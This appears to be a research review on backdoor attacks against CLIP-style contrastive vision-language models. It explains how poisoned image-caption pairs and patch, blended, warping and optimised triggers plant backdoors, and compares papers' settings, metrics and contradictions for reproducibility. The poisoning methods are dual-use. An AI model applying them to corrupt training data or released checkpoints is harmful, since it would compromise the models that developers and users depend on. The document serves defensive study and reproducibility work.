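# Experimental settings and reproducibility in backdoor attacks on contrastive vision-language models

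## How a backdoor experiment on CLIP is set up

A contrastive vision-language model is a neural network that learns from captioned images to measure how well an image and a text match. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Developers use it to classify and search images, and as a component of larger models.

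A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes such a model match any image carrying a particular mark, the trigger, with a class the attacker chose, the target class. On other images, the model behaves normally. Nobody reviews hundreds of millions of image-text pairs from the web by hand, so an attacker who posts a few doctored pairs may get them into the training data. Researchers study this threat by planting a backdoor themselves, measuring how often it works and, in many papers, trying to remove it. The percentages they publish depend on many experimental choices, most of which only make sense if you know how CLIP learns.

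### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into an embedding with the same number of entries. The image encoder can be a vision transformer or a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, and the text encoder is a transformer. All embeddings are unit vectors in the same space, so the inner product of two embeddings equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

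Training pulls matching images and captions together in this space and pushes the others apart. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, give the loss for a batch of N pairs in essentially this form, where I_j is the embedding of the j-th image, T_j the embedding of its caption, and τ a number that the model learns, the temperature:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

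In the first sum, the fraction compares an image's similarity to its own caption with its similarity to all N captions in the batch. It works like the probability of picking the right caption for that image. The loss is close to zero when this probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. The second sum does the same for picking the right image for each caption. A smaller temperature magnifies differences in similarity. The N true pairs count as matches and the other N × (N − 1) combinations as mismatches, and the formula contains no classes.

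CLIP can classify images without further training or labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a tench fish", and computes its embedding. CLIP predicts the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. The wording of the captions affects accuracy, and CLIP comes with 80 templates for writing them. Alternatively, a user can keep only the image encoder and train a small classifier on its embeddings.

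### How poisoned pairs create the link

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to plant backdoors in contrastive vision-language models. To make the poisoned set, they add the trigger to ordinary images and replace each caption with one that names the target. They leave the rest of the training data unchanged.

A small example shows why this is enough. Suppose the target is "banana" and a batch holds two pairs: a photo of a dog with a small patch in the corner, captioned "a photo of a banana", and an ordinary photo of a boat, captioned as a boat. Early in training the dog photo is about equally similar to both captions, say 0.1, so the fraction for that image is one half and its negative logarithm adds 0.69 to the first sum. If training raises the similarity with the banana caption to 0.3, and the temperature is 0.1, the fraction rises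 to 0.88 and the contribution falls to 0.13. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the embedding of the patched dog photo towards that of the banana caption.

The next poisoned pair might show a street with the same patch, and the one after that a kitchen. Many clean dog photos have captions about dogs, which keeps dog-like features tied to the word "dog". The patch is the only thing in the poisoned images that always appears with a banana caption, so the model can lower its loss on all of them at once by letting the patch determine the embedding.

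Carlini and Terzis point out that the model could also lower the loss by leaving the image's embedding where it is and moving the caption's embedding towards it. That would spoil the text encoder, whereas the attacker here wants to spoil the image encoder. They therefore used many different captions that mention the target, since moving one kind of image is simpler than moving every caption. The variety of the captions is thus part of the attack, although it is easy to overlook when describing one.

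A backdoor changes how CLIP embeds images that contain the trigger. Bansal and colleagues compared the embeddings of 500 images with those of copies carrying a faint noise trigger. The distances they report correspond to a cosine similarity between an image and its copy of about 0.8 in a CLIP model without a backdoor and about 0.19 in the poisoned model. In the poisoned model, the triggered copies also formed their own cluster, largely regardless of what the pictures showed.

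### Trigger families

Most triggers come from earlier work on ordinary image classifiers, and the versions that researchers use on CLIP are not always the original ones.

The classic trigger is a patch. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) used marks such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, which made a traffic-sign classifier misread the sign. In CLIP papers, "BadNet" usually means a small square pasted in a fixed corner or at a random position.

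A blended trigger covers the whole image faintly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, computed the blended image as α · k + (1 − α) · x, where x is the original image, k is a pattern such as a cartoon or random noise, and α sets how strongly the pattern shows. They noted that an attacker can use a small α in the training data, which people might inspect, and a larger one at test time to make the backdoor work more often.

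A warping trigger bends the image slightly without adding anything to it. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) moved the points of a coarse grid by small random amounts and smoothed the result into one fixed distortion for all images. They also trained on correctly labelled images with other, random distortions, because without this "noise mode" their models learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. Bansal and colleagues left out the noise mode and used a much denser grid, so their "WaNet" results on CLIP are for a rather different attack.

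The label-consistent attack, in which every poisoned image keeps a correct label, is a similar case. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) found that adding a trigger to correctly labelled images of the target class hardly works on a classifier, because the model can recognise the class without the trigger. Turner and colleagues had to distort the images first to make them harder to classify. Bansal and colleagues skipped the distortion and put a plain patch on images whose captions already mentioned bananas, which worked on CLIP for about 84% of test images. The plain version evidently belongs in CLIP experiments, although Turner and colleagues had rejected it as ineffective.

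An optimised trigger is one that the attacker computes with the help of the model. Two different attacks are called BadCLIP, so they are distinguished here by first author as Liang-BadCLIP and Bai-BadCLIP. In Liang-BadCLIP (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, *BadCLIP*, 2024), the attacker searches for a visual pattern that, before any poisoning, already places an image near the target's captions and real photos of the target. Planting the backdoor then requires only small changes to the weights, and later training on clean data conflicts with it less. *BadCLIP++* (2026) builds on this approach with a small trigger in the style of a QR code.

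Text-side triggers appear in the caption. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) lists triggers in one modality that disturb its alignment with the other as a separate category. Carlini and Terzis confirmed that the text encoder can be attacked but studied images, as has most later work. Liang and colleagues define both a text trigger and a visual one. In practice, they write the text trigger into natural descriptions of the target, since an attacker usually cannot alter the class captions that users will write.

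### Four attack settings

The same trigger can get into a model in different ways, and the attacker's powers differ a great deal between them.

In from-scratch poisoning, the attacker controls only some of the training pairs. The victim collects the data, chooses the architecture and trains a new CLIP model, and the attacker has no control over how anyone uses it afterwards. Carlini and Terzis use this setting, which is the closest to the concern that attackers could poison training data collected from the web. Studying it takes a lot of compute. They needed roughly 100 GPU-hours to train each model on Conceptual Captions, which has 3 million pairs, compared with the 400 million used for the original CLIP. Models trained on this smaller dataset are also less accurate. Those of Bansal and colleagues classified about 19% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 59.6% for OpenAI's public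 ResNet-50 version.

Fine-tuning poisoning starts from that stronger public model. The attacker trains it a little further on a mixture of clean and poisoned pairs, then puts the result online for others to download. The attacker therefore controls the data, the training run and the released checkpoint (the saved weights). Liang and colleagues also assume full access to the model's structure and weights, which lets them optimise the trigger. They add that an attacker could publish only the poisoned dataset and leave the training to the victim. Fine-tuning poisoning takes much less computing than from-scratch poisoning, but it assumes a more powerful attacker, and it puts the backdoor into a model that has already learned to recognise concepts such as dogs and bananas well.

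An attacker who modifies an encoder directly does not need poisoned captions. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) starts from a clean image encoder, a set of unlabelled images and at least one reference picture of the target. It adjusts the encoder's weights to bring the embeddings of triggered images close to those of the reference pictures, while keeping the embeddings of clean images and of the reference pictures near their original values. The attacker has full control of the encoder but no access to the data or training of any classifier that a customer later builds on it. Because the attack uses no poisoned pairs, it has no poison count to compare with those of other attacks.

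Prompt learning adapts CLIP with very few examples by replacing the hand-written words "a photo of a" with a few learned vectors, placed before the class name in the text encoder's input. *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) considers a customer who buys this service from a dishonest supplier. CLIP's weights stay frozen. The attacker uses 16 images per class to jointly train a faint noise pattern, which serves as the trigger, and a small network that generates the prompt from each image. Adding the trigger to an image then changes both the image's embedding and the class captions it is compared with. Cleaning CLIP's encoders afterwards cannot remove the backdoor, because they do not contain it.

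### What experimenters measure

The main figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test images for which the model gives the attacker's target. Turner and colleagues define it as a conditional probability:

$$\text{ASR}=\Pr\left[f(T(x))=y_{\text{target}}\mid y\neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

Here T adds the trigger to an image x, f is the model's prediction and y is the image's true class. The condition after the bar excludes images whose true class is the target, because a correct answer on those would count as a success for the attacker. The exclusion matters little on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, a model that ignored the trigger and classified everything correctly would score 10% if the target images were included. Not every paper computes the figure the same way.

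Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without a trigger. CLIP papers usually measure it by zero-shot classification on ImageNet. It needs to be compared with the same model's accuracy before the attack, since a large drop would reveal the backdoor. When Bansal and colleagues poisoned the public CLIP model by fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.4% while the ASR rose from 0% to 94.6%. Chen and colleagues also tested a wrong key, a pattern used in place of the trigger but different from the one in the training data. If the wrong key also leads to the target, the model has learned a broader rule than intended.

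The poison count is the number of poisoned pairs, and the poisoning rate is that number divided by all the training pairs in the stage where the poison comes in. For 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million:

$$\frac{300}{3{,}000{,}000}=0.0001=0.01\%$$

It matters whether the model is poisoned while training from scratch or during fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues used 1,500 poisoned pairs both when they trained from scratch on 3 million pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.05%, and when they fine-tuned on 500,000, a rate of 0.3%. Neither the count nor the rate alone is enough to describe the experiment, and neither reflects the 400 million clean pairs that the fine-tuned model had already learned from.

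### The choices behind a result

Before there is any number to report, then, an experimenter has to settle at least the following:

- The attack setting, and the checkpoint from which training starts, if there is one.
- The image encoder's architecture and size.
- The training data and the number of pairs in it.
- The trigger: its pattern, size, strength and position, in the training images and again in the test images.
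- The target class. Bansal and colleagues chose "banana"; a later defence paper, *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), has "umbrella".
- The poison count, which images receive the trigger and which captions go with them.
- The training recipe, including the batch size, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.
- The test set, the class captions for zero-shot classification and the exact ASR formula.
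- The number of models to train with the same settings.

A study of a defence needs all of these too, because it starts from a backdoored model. To test a cleaning method, for example, researchers train that model further, usually on clean data, and measure the ASR again. The remaining ASR depends on both the cleaning method and how strongly the attack tied the trigger to the target. The defence also has its own settings, such as the amount of clean data and the learning rate, and their best values may well differ between backdoored models.

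Experiments by Bansal and colleagues show how much a defence's measured success can depend on the trigger. Their defence, CleanCLIP, continues training on clean pairs and adds a second loss that matches each image and each caption with an altered copy of itself. They applied it with 10,000 clean pairs to models that each had 1,500 poisoned examples in their training data. Before cleaning, the patch and the warp both had an ASR above 99%. Cleaning reduced the ASR to 0.16% for the warp but only to 53% for the patch. Testing only the warp would have suggested that 10,000 clean pairs were more than enough.

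## What papers say about their own settings

The easiest way to compare backdoor experiments is to read the papers' descriptions of them. This takes no computing time and quickly reveals experiments that share a name but differ in most of their details.

The table below compares eight papers from 2021 to 2026. Three of them are familiar from above: those by Carlini and Terzis and Bansal and colleagues, and the one on Liang-BadCLIP. The other five are:

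- Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, introduced RoCLIP, a defence for the original training run. Every few epochs (passes through the data), it pairs each image with the most similar caption from a random pool instead of the image's own caption.
- Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, proposed PAR, a cleaning method that pushes a model's embeddings away from their poisoned values while training it normally on clean pairs.
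- Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C² ATTACK*, add no mark to the images. Their trigger is a concept that some images already contain, such as an airplane, and they change the labels of those images.
- *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* uses an image-segmentation model to find the trigger and then selects clean data for its cleaning method, EftCLIP.
- Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, presented CASCADE, which looks for poisoned pairs in the training data.

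CC3M stands for Conceptual Captions 3M. A dash marks a setting that this comparison does not cover, though the paper may still report it. The Liang-BadCLIP row follows the description by Singh and colleagues.

| Setup | Starting model | Training data | Poison count and rate | Trigger | Target class | Epochs | Batch size | Optimiser, learning rate | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
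| Carlini and Terzis | Untrained ResNet-50 | CC3M, 3 million pairs | Up to 1,500 (0.05%) | 16×16 patch, fixed or random position | — | 30 | 1,024 | Momentum SGD, 0.0005 | — |
| Bansal and colleagues, from scratch | Untrained ResNet-50 | CC3M, 3 million pairs | 1,500 (0.05%) | 16×16 noise patch, random position; three others | Banana | 64 | 128 | AdamW, 0.0005 | None of these |
| Bansal and colleagues, fine-tuning | OpenAI's ResNet-50 | 500,000 pairs from CC3M | 1,500 (0.3%) | Noise patch | Banana | 5 | Not stated | AdamW, 0.000001 | Batch size |
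| Yang and colleagues | Untrained ResNet-50 | 1 million pairs from CC3M | 150 (0.015%) | 16×16 colour patch, top left | Random ImageNet class | 24 | 512 | Not stated | Optimiser, learning rate |
| Liang-BadCLIP | OpenAI's ResNet-50 | — | 0.3% | Optimised 16×16 patch | Banana | — | — | — | — |
| Singh and colleagues | OpenAI's ResNet-50 or ViT-B/32 | 400,000 pairs from CC3M | 2,000 (0.5%) | 16×16 striped patch; several others | Banana | 5 | 256 | AdamW, 0.00001 | None of these |
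| Hu and colleagues | OpenAI's ViT-B/16, last nine layers trained | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (50,000 images each), Tiny ImageNet (100,000) | 1% in one place, 99% in another | A concept in the image | Airplane on CIFAR-10 | 1 on CIFAR, 3 on Tiny ImageNet | Not in the implementation details | Adam, 0.00001 | Batch size |
| *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* | Untrained ResNet-50 | CC3M, 3 million pairs | 1,500 (0.05%) | Patch, random position; three others | Umbrella | 64 | 128 | AdamW, 0.0005 | Patch size in the main runs; how the 400-million-pair model was poisoned |
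| Chen and colleagues (CASCADE) | ResNet-50 | CC3M | 0.5% | Nine attacks | — | — | — | — | — |

The most common poison count in the table, 1,500, appears in more than one kind of experiment. With this count, Bansal and colleagues use poisoned pairs 96,000 times when training from scratch for 64 epochs, but 7,500 times when fine-tuning for five. The corresponding total is 10,000 for Singh and colleagues and 3,600 for Yang and colleagues.

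Batch size is another difference. At a poisoning rate of 0.05% and a batch size of 128, a poisoned pair appears in about one batch in 16. In Singh and colleagues' settings, the average batch contains 1.28 poisoned pairs, and more than a third of batches contain at least two. This might matter because the contrastive loss treats every other caption in a batch as a mismatch, even one that names the same target.

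Bansal and colleagues do not give the batch size for poisoning the public CLIP model, so anyone who repeats the experiment from the text alone has to guess it. The attack took about 39,000 weight updates if the batch size was 64, which they use for cleaning, and half as many if it was 128, which they use for training from scratch.

Documents like these can show that two setups differ, and often by how much, but not whether the difference affects the result. For example, Bansal and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both put a noise patch backdoor into OpenAI's ResNet-50 model with "banana" as the target. The second group used a higher poisoning rate and ten times the learning rate, then cleaned the model with different CleanCLIP settings. The ASR after cleaning was still similar, at 17% in the first paper and 14.5% in the second. The changes may hardly matter, or stronger cleaning may have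 offset a stronger backdoor. Finding out would require changing one setting at a time.

### How the conventions spread

The shared settings mostly started as practical choices. Bansal and colleagues explain that CC3M suited their storage and computing resources and that earlier studies had used it. Yang and colleagues lacked the resources to use the whole dataset, so they used a random third. In 2025, *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* cited both limited resources and recent studies' use of CC3M as reasons for choosing it.

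ResNet-50 has a similar history. It was one of the image encoders OpenAI released, and the early papers adopted it as a default. Singh and colleagues evaluate it first because they consider it the standard test-bed for attacks and defences on CLIP. Chen and colleagues choose it for CASCADE because prior defences used it. Hu and colleagues are the exception in the table, using only vision transformers. They also work with labelled images and a trained classifier, which alone would make their results hard to compare with the others.

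The choice of "banana" as the target class seems to have no particular justification. Bansal and colleagues introduce it only as a class from ImageNet and use it throughout their experiments. Singh and colleagues also use it, describing it as prevalent in the literature and citing two papers, CleanCLIP and Liang-BadCLIP. They cite the same two for the 16×16 patch being common. Two papers are thin support for a convention, although Singh and colleagues also try "refrigerator" and "strawberry" as targets.

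The 16×16 patch is a convention about size only:

- Bansal and colleagues draw each pixel from a normal distribution and put the patch at a random position.
- Yang and colleagues enlarge a random 4×4 grid of colours, which gives a smoother pattern, and always put it in the top left corner.
- Singh and colleagues fill the patch with coloured stripes one pixel wide.
- Liang-BadCLIP computes the pattern with the help of the model.

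On a standard 224×224 image, all of these cover about 0.5% of the area. For a larger encoder that takes 336×336 images, Singh and colleagues use a 32×32 patch, which covers 0.9%. They also double the poisoning rate to 1% and train for eight epochs instead of five, because five did not bring the ASR on ImageNet above 95% for both of the attacks they tried. Choosing some settings by the attack's success is reasonable when the aim is to test a defence against a strong backdoor, but it makes the ASR before cleaning a poor measure of how easily that encoder can be backdoored.

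Carlini and Terzis tested up to 1,500 poisoned pairs. Bansal and colleagues made 1,500 their default, and *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* repeats it along with the rest of their recipe for training from scratch, including the 10,000 steps of learning-rate warm-up. Bansal and colleagues poison 1,500 existing training pairs, whereas the later paper describes adding 1,500 poisoned pairs to the clean data, but this barely affects the poisoning rate.

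The later paper also appears to have reused published results. Its table gives the public CLIP model's clean accuracy and ASR before the attack, after poisoning and after CleanCLIP. All six numbers, including the final ASR of 17%, are identical to those published by Bansal and colleagues. Its figures for two other models match those of Yang and colleagues. The undefended model trained on 1 million pairs has a clean accuracy of 9.6% on ImageNet and an ASR of 78%, while RoCLIP has 6.63% and 0%. Separately trained models are unlikely to agree this closely, so the baseline rows were probably copied.

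Copying baselines is common and saves a lot of computing, but here the target class had changed. Bansal and colleagues obtained their 17% with "banana", and Yang and colleagues used a random ImageNet class. EftCLIP's own result of 13.87% is for "umbrella", if the paper's description of its attack applies to that model too. The paper attributes the gap of about three percentage points between EftCLIP and CleanCLIP to a better choice of cleaning data, but the gap could also come from the change of target or from a difference in the poisoned models.

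### When a citation hides a change

A phrase such as "following previous work" can give the impression that two experiments share a setting when they do not. Chen and colleagues write that they follow previous works in setting CASCADE's poisoning rate to 0.5%, but they cite CleanCLIP, whose two main setups use 0.05% and 0.3%. On all 3 million pairs of CC3M, 0.5% would be 15,000 poisoned pairs, ten times as many as CleanCLIP used. Someone may have dropped a zero from 0.05%. The number may also have come from Singh and colleagues, whose default is 0.5%, or from another paper with the same default. Or Chen and colleagues may have meant the citation to cover their general approach and not the number.

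Singh and colleagues instead put the poisoning rate in CleanCLIP and Liang-BadCLIP at 0.3% and state that their own default is higher. The 0.3% figure is correct for CleanCLIP's fine-tuning setup, which is the relevant one for them, but most of CleanCLIP's experiments use models trained from scratch at 0.05%. Later papers give three different rates for CleanCLIP: 0.05% where they repeat its main recipe, 0.3% where they describe its fine-tuning, and 0.5% in CASCADE.

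Papers can also describe the same defence differently. Singh and colleagues write that RoCLIP uses AutoAugment, a collection of strong image distortions. The RoCLIP paper, by Yang and colleagues, lists cropping, flipping, colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring, but does not mention AutoAugment. The released RoCLIP code may differ from the paper, and Singh and colleagues worked from the code. They argue that defences based on strong distortions fail when the trigger does not resemble any of those distortions, and judging whether this applies to RoCLIP requires knowing which distortions it used.

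EftCLIP is even less accurate about RoCLIP, which it describes as a method that identifies and removes poisoned pairs and typically needs a large amount of clean data. Yang and colleagues designed RoCLIP for cases where no clean dataset is available, and it trains on the poisoned data without removing any pairs.

The most cited number in the field differs between versions of the same paper. In the first version of their abstract, from June 2021, Carlini and Terzis wrote that poisoning 150 of 3 million images, or 0.005%, was enough for a backdoor. The second version changes this to 300 images, or 0.01%, the figure later papers usually repeat. Singh and colleagues also repeat it, but credit it to two later papers, including Liang-BadCLIP.

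### Two attacks called BadCLIP

Two different attacks published at CVPR 2024 are called "BadCLIP". Liang-BadCLIP relies on fine-tuning, while Bai-BadCLIP relies on learned prompts. Papers that use one of them as a baseline tend to call it just "BadCLIP", so it is easy to confuse the two when collecting results from several papers.

Hu and colleagues mention both BadCLIP attacks in their review of earlier work and use Bai-BadCLIP as a baseline. On CIFAR-10, they report an ASR of 99.6% for "BadCLIP" without a defence and 0.2% after fine-tuning on clean data. Singh and colleagues use "BadCLIP" to mean Liang-BadCLIP. On ImageNet, they report an ASR of 98.8% before cleaning and 40.1% after fine-tuning with CleanCLIP. The attacks, models and defences all differ, so comparing these numbers can't show whether fine-tuning works better on small datasets.

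Hu and colleagues also do not make clear exactly what they ran. Fine-tuning CLIP's encoders should not remove a backdoor that is in the prompts, so they must have adapted the attack to their setting, in which CLIP's image encoder feeds an ordinary classifier. Their description of the baselines does not explain how. The passage on BadCLIP ends with leftover interface text from the chatbot Claude, which makes it weak evidence about the experiment.

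### Contradictions inside papers

Sometimes a paper gives two values for the same setting, and arithmetic shows which is right. Carlini and Terzis list 0.0005% as the lowest of three poisoning rates in their main backdoor experiment, but the figure for that experiment covers 150 to 1,500 poisoned examples. In a dataset of 3 million pairs, 0.0005% would be only 15 examples. The abstract of the first version gives 0.005% as the rate for 150 images, so the rate in the text almost certainly has one zero too many.

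Hu and colleagues set the poisoning rate at 1% in their method section, but their appendix puts it at 99% "in every experiment". The poisoning rate cannot be 99%, because a model trained with the target label on 99% of its images could not reach the 97.8% clean accuracy they report on CIFAR-10. They also test rates between 0.1% and 1% in a separate experiment. The 99 may be a percentile cutoff, since they poison the images that score highest for the trigger concept. At a rate of 1%, they would poison 500 images each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 1,000 on Tiny ImageNet.

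According to the same passage, "airplane" is the trigger concept in every experiment, but the results tables list at least ten concepts for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, "airplane" is also the target class. The images that score highest for the airplane concept are presumably mostly airplanes, so their correct label is already the target. The paper defines ASR as the share of wrong predictions on poisoned data but does not explain how it counts such images, so an ASR of 100% for this concept is hard to interpret.

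Yang and colleagues report an ASR of 37.5% in one table and 42.3% in another for what looks like the same undefended model, trained on 100,000 pairs. The model's other scores are the same in both tables. Yang and colleagues describe measuring ASR on 300 test images, in which case 42.3% corresponds to 127 images, but 37.5% would be 112.5. The higher value is more plausible if they used 300 images here too.

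The most important contradiction in the CleanCLIP paper is about the weight of the second loss, the one on altered copies. The paper sets this weight to 8 in section 7.3, where it varies the number of poisoned pairs. In section 7.4, where it varies the amount of training data, it first states that the cleaning settings are the same as in 7.3, but a few lines later it gives the weight as 1.

Their own numbers suggest that the table in 7.4 mixes the two:

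| ASR after CleanCLIP, with 1,500 poisoned pairs | 500,000 training pairs | 3 million training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Table in section 7.4 | 24.66% | 7.7% |
| Weight 1, from statements elsewhere in the paper | 24.66% | 10.46% |
| Weight 8, from statements elsewhere in the paper | 14% | 7.7% |

The value of 7.7% also appears in section 7.3, where the weight is 8, while the paper's main experiment, with a weight of 1, gives 10.46%. According to the text, the ASR for the smaller dataset is 24.66% with a weight of 1 and 14% with a weight of 8. If the table does compare results from different weights, more training data still goes with a lower ASR after cleaning, but at a fixed weight the ASR falls by a factor of about two, compared with more than three in the table.

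The paper's other slips matter less. For the blended trigger, one table reports an ASR of 9.8% after cleaning with 100,000 pairs from CC3M, and another reports 7.2%. The average ASR before cleaning is 95.93% in the text but 95.53% in the table, and the four individual results support the table's figure.

Bansal and colleagues report two different epoch counts for one of their cleaning experiments, which used captioned images from two other datasets, MSCOCO and SBU Captions. According to the text, the best results came from 10 epochs, but the caption of the table with those results gives 5. Both passages give a learning rate of 0.0005, 50 times the paper's usual value for cleaning, so five extra epochs could change the weights considerably. Ten is the default elsewhere in the paper, which slightly favours the text, but the reported results don't show which number is correct. Finding out would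 require the original training scripts or logs.

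## How the number of poisoned examples changes the result

Several groups have run sweeps that vary the poison count or the dataset size while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed, to isolate the effect of that setting. Results within a single recipe are fairly consistent. Once an attacker has a few dozen to a few hundred poisoned pairs, adding more usually raises the ASR very little. However, results are inconsistent across recipes. With 300 poisoned pairs in the same dataset of 3 million, the reported ASR is about 50% in one paper and 98.1% in another.

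### More poison in the same dataset

Bansal and colleagues trained three models from scratch on CC3M, with 75, 300 and 1,500 poisoned pairs. The attack success rates were 95.26%, 98.1% and 99.94%. Using 20 times as many poisoned pairs raised the rate by less than five percentage points, but it could not have risen much more. The trigger failed on about 2,400 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with 75 poisoned pairs and on about 30 with 1,500, which shows the difference more clearly.

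Poisoning during fine-tuning gives a similar curve. Singh and colleagues kept the training set at 400,000 pairs and varied only how many carried the striped patch. The attack success rate was 92% at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, or 200 pairs, and quickly rose to 99% at higher rates.

Text triggers also need few examples. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added a rare word or a fixed sentence to captions and paired them with pictures of boats, so that any search query containing the trigger would return boats. They trained the model on 1 million image-caption pairs from CC3M. With 50 to 75 poisoned pairs, the rate at which the target appeared in the first five results (Hit@5) passed 80%.

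Carlini and Terzis ran the most careful sweep, training eight models for each combination of five poison counts, from 75 to 1,500, and two ways of placing the patch. To limit the number of models needed, they replaced the ASR with a less variable measure, the backdoor z-score. This is the average similarity between the embeddings of two triggered images minus the average for two ordinary images, divided by the spread of the similarities between ordinary images. The effect of adding poisoned pairs depended on patch placement. With the patch in a fixed corner, 75 poisoned pairs gave a z-score of 2.5, and Carlini and Terzis reported that more pairs helped only marginally. With the patch in random positions, 75 pairs gave a score near zero, but the score rose steeply with more pairs, and above 300 pairs random placement was the stronger attack.

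Repetition on this scale also occurs by accident. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake in CC3M, all with the same caption. They recovered a trigger pattern for this caption from a model trained on the dataset, and the pattern worked on 92% of ImageNet test images.

### Why 300 poisoned pairs gave 50% in one paper and 98% in another

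Carlini and Terzis and Bansal and colleagues both trained a ResNet-50 CLIP model from scratch on CC3M with 300 poisoned pairs. Almost everything else differed:

| | Carlini and Terzis | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ASR with 300 poisoned pairs | About 50% | 98.1% |
| Epochs | 30 | 64 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 128 |
| Optimiser, learning rate | Momentum SGD, 0.0002 | AdamW, 0.0005 |
| 16×16 patch | Checkerboard, upper left corner | Random noise, random position |
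| Captions of poisoned pairs | Captions from the dataset that mention the target | Proxy captions such as "a photo of a banana" |
| Target class | Apparently a random ImageNet class for each model | Banana |
| Models trained | 32 | 1 |

(The paper by Carlini and Terzis gives a learning rate of 0.0002, not the 0.0005 listed in the earlier table of settings.)

Two simple calculations show how different the training was. The number of poison presentations, or how many times training uses a poisoned pair, was 300 × 30 = 9,000 in the first paper and 300 × 64 = 19,200 in the second. The number of update steps, each of which adjusts the weights once, is the number of pairs times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size:

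$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000\times 30}{1{,}024}\approx 88{,}000\qquad\qquad \frac{3{,}000{,}000\times 64}{128}=1{,}500{,}000$$

The second model thus had about twice as many poison presentations and 17 times as many updates. No experiment in these papers isolates the cause of the difference in results, and some of their other findings count against the explanation that the second model learned the backdoor better because it trained for longer.

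The number of presentations is probably not the main reason. Bansal and colleagues used 75 poisoned pairs for a total of only 4,800 presentations, about half as many as Carlini and Terzis used with 300 pairs, and their model still reached 95.26%.

Patch placement makes the disagreement harder to explain. With 75 patches in random positions, Carlini and Terzis found a z-score of nearly zero and concluded that the model could not learn the trigger. Bansal and colleagues also used random positions, but their trigger worked on 95% of images. Something else in their setup must have outweighed the effect of random placement.

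The evidence on update steps is less clear. Carlini and Terzis varied the dataset size from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. If they trained for 30 epochs each time, as they report for all their experiments, the number of updates varied by a factor of 60. With 300 poisoned pairs, the z-score hardly changed. But the larger datasets also diluted the poison, which could have cancelled out any benefit from more updates. AdamW, which scales updates separately for each weight, could also behave differently from momentum SGD over 1.5 million steps.

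Huang and colleagues report a third result for the same kind of attack. They reached an ASR of 100% with a 16×16 patch, "banana" as the target and a poisoning rate of 0.01% on CC3M. Expired links had left them with 2.3 million pairs, so 0.01% would be about 230 poisoned pairs. They write that they took their hyperparameters from Carlini and Terzis and reproduced the earlier results, although the original ASR at this rate was half as high. If they did use 30 epochs and batches of 1,024, then 6,900 presentations of poisoned pairs and about 67,000 updates were enough to reach 100%. Both figures are lower than Carlini and Terzis's, so longer training would not explain the higher ASR.

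The two experiments with a high ASR also share the target "banana" and captions written from templates. The captions may well explain the high ASR. Zero-shot classification uses the same kind of template, so these poisoned pairs train the model on almost exactly the match that the test measures. Carlini and Terzis deliberately avoided template captions in their backdoor experiments, since using them assumes that the attacker knows how people will use the model. Their triggered images may have ended up close to sentences that mention the target, but not always closest to the target's class caption. Their embeddings are consistent with this. At 0.01% poison, pairs of triggered images had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary images. The model had clearly learned to recognise the patch, but the ASR was only 50%.

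The choice of target class could add to the problem. Carlini and Terzis chose a random ImageNet class for each attack on a single image, and they say their backdoor experiments followed the same protocol. Many of these classes rarely appear in captions. In a corpus of 1 million captions, Yao and colleagues found fewer than 30 suitable texts for more than half of the ImageNet classes. By contrast, Bansal and colleagues found at least 1,500 images in CC3M with "banana" in the caption, which they used for their label-consistent attack. An average over 32 random classes may therefore include several with few suitable captions.

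This evidence is circumstantial. A direct test would repeat one of the two recipes with only the captions swapped for the other's, then only the target class, and so on through the table. At roughly 100 GPU-hours per model, one run per change would be feasible, though several would be better.

### Count or rate?

When the dataset size is fixed, the number of poisoned examples and the poisoning rate rise and fall together, so an experimenter has to vary the dataset size to separate their effects.

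Carlini and Terzis varied the size of the training set while keeping the number of poisoned pairs at 300, then repeated this with 75, always with the patch in a fixed corner. With 300, the z-score stayed almost constant from 50,000 training pairs to 3 million, even though the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, the z-score was just as high for training sets of up to about a million pairs but dropped at two and three million.

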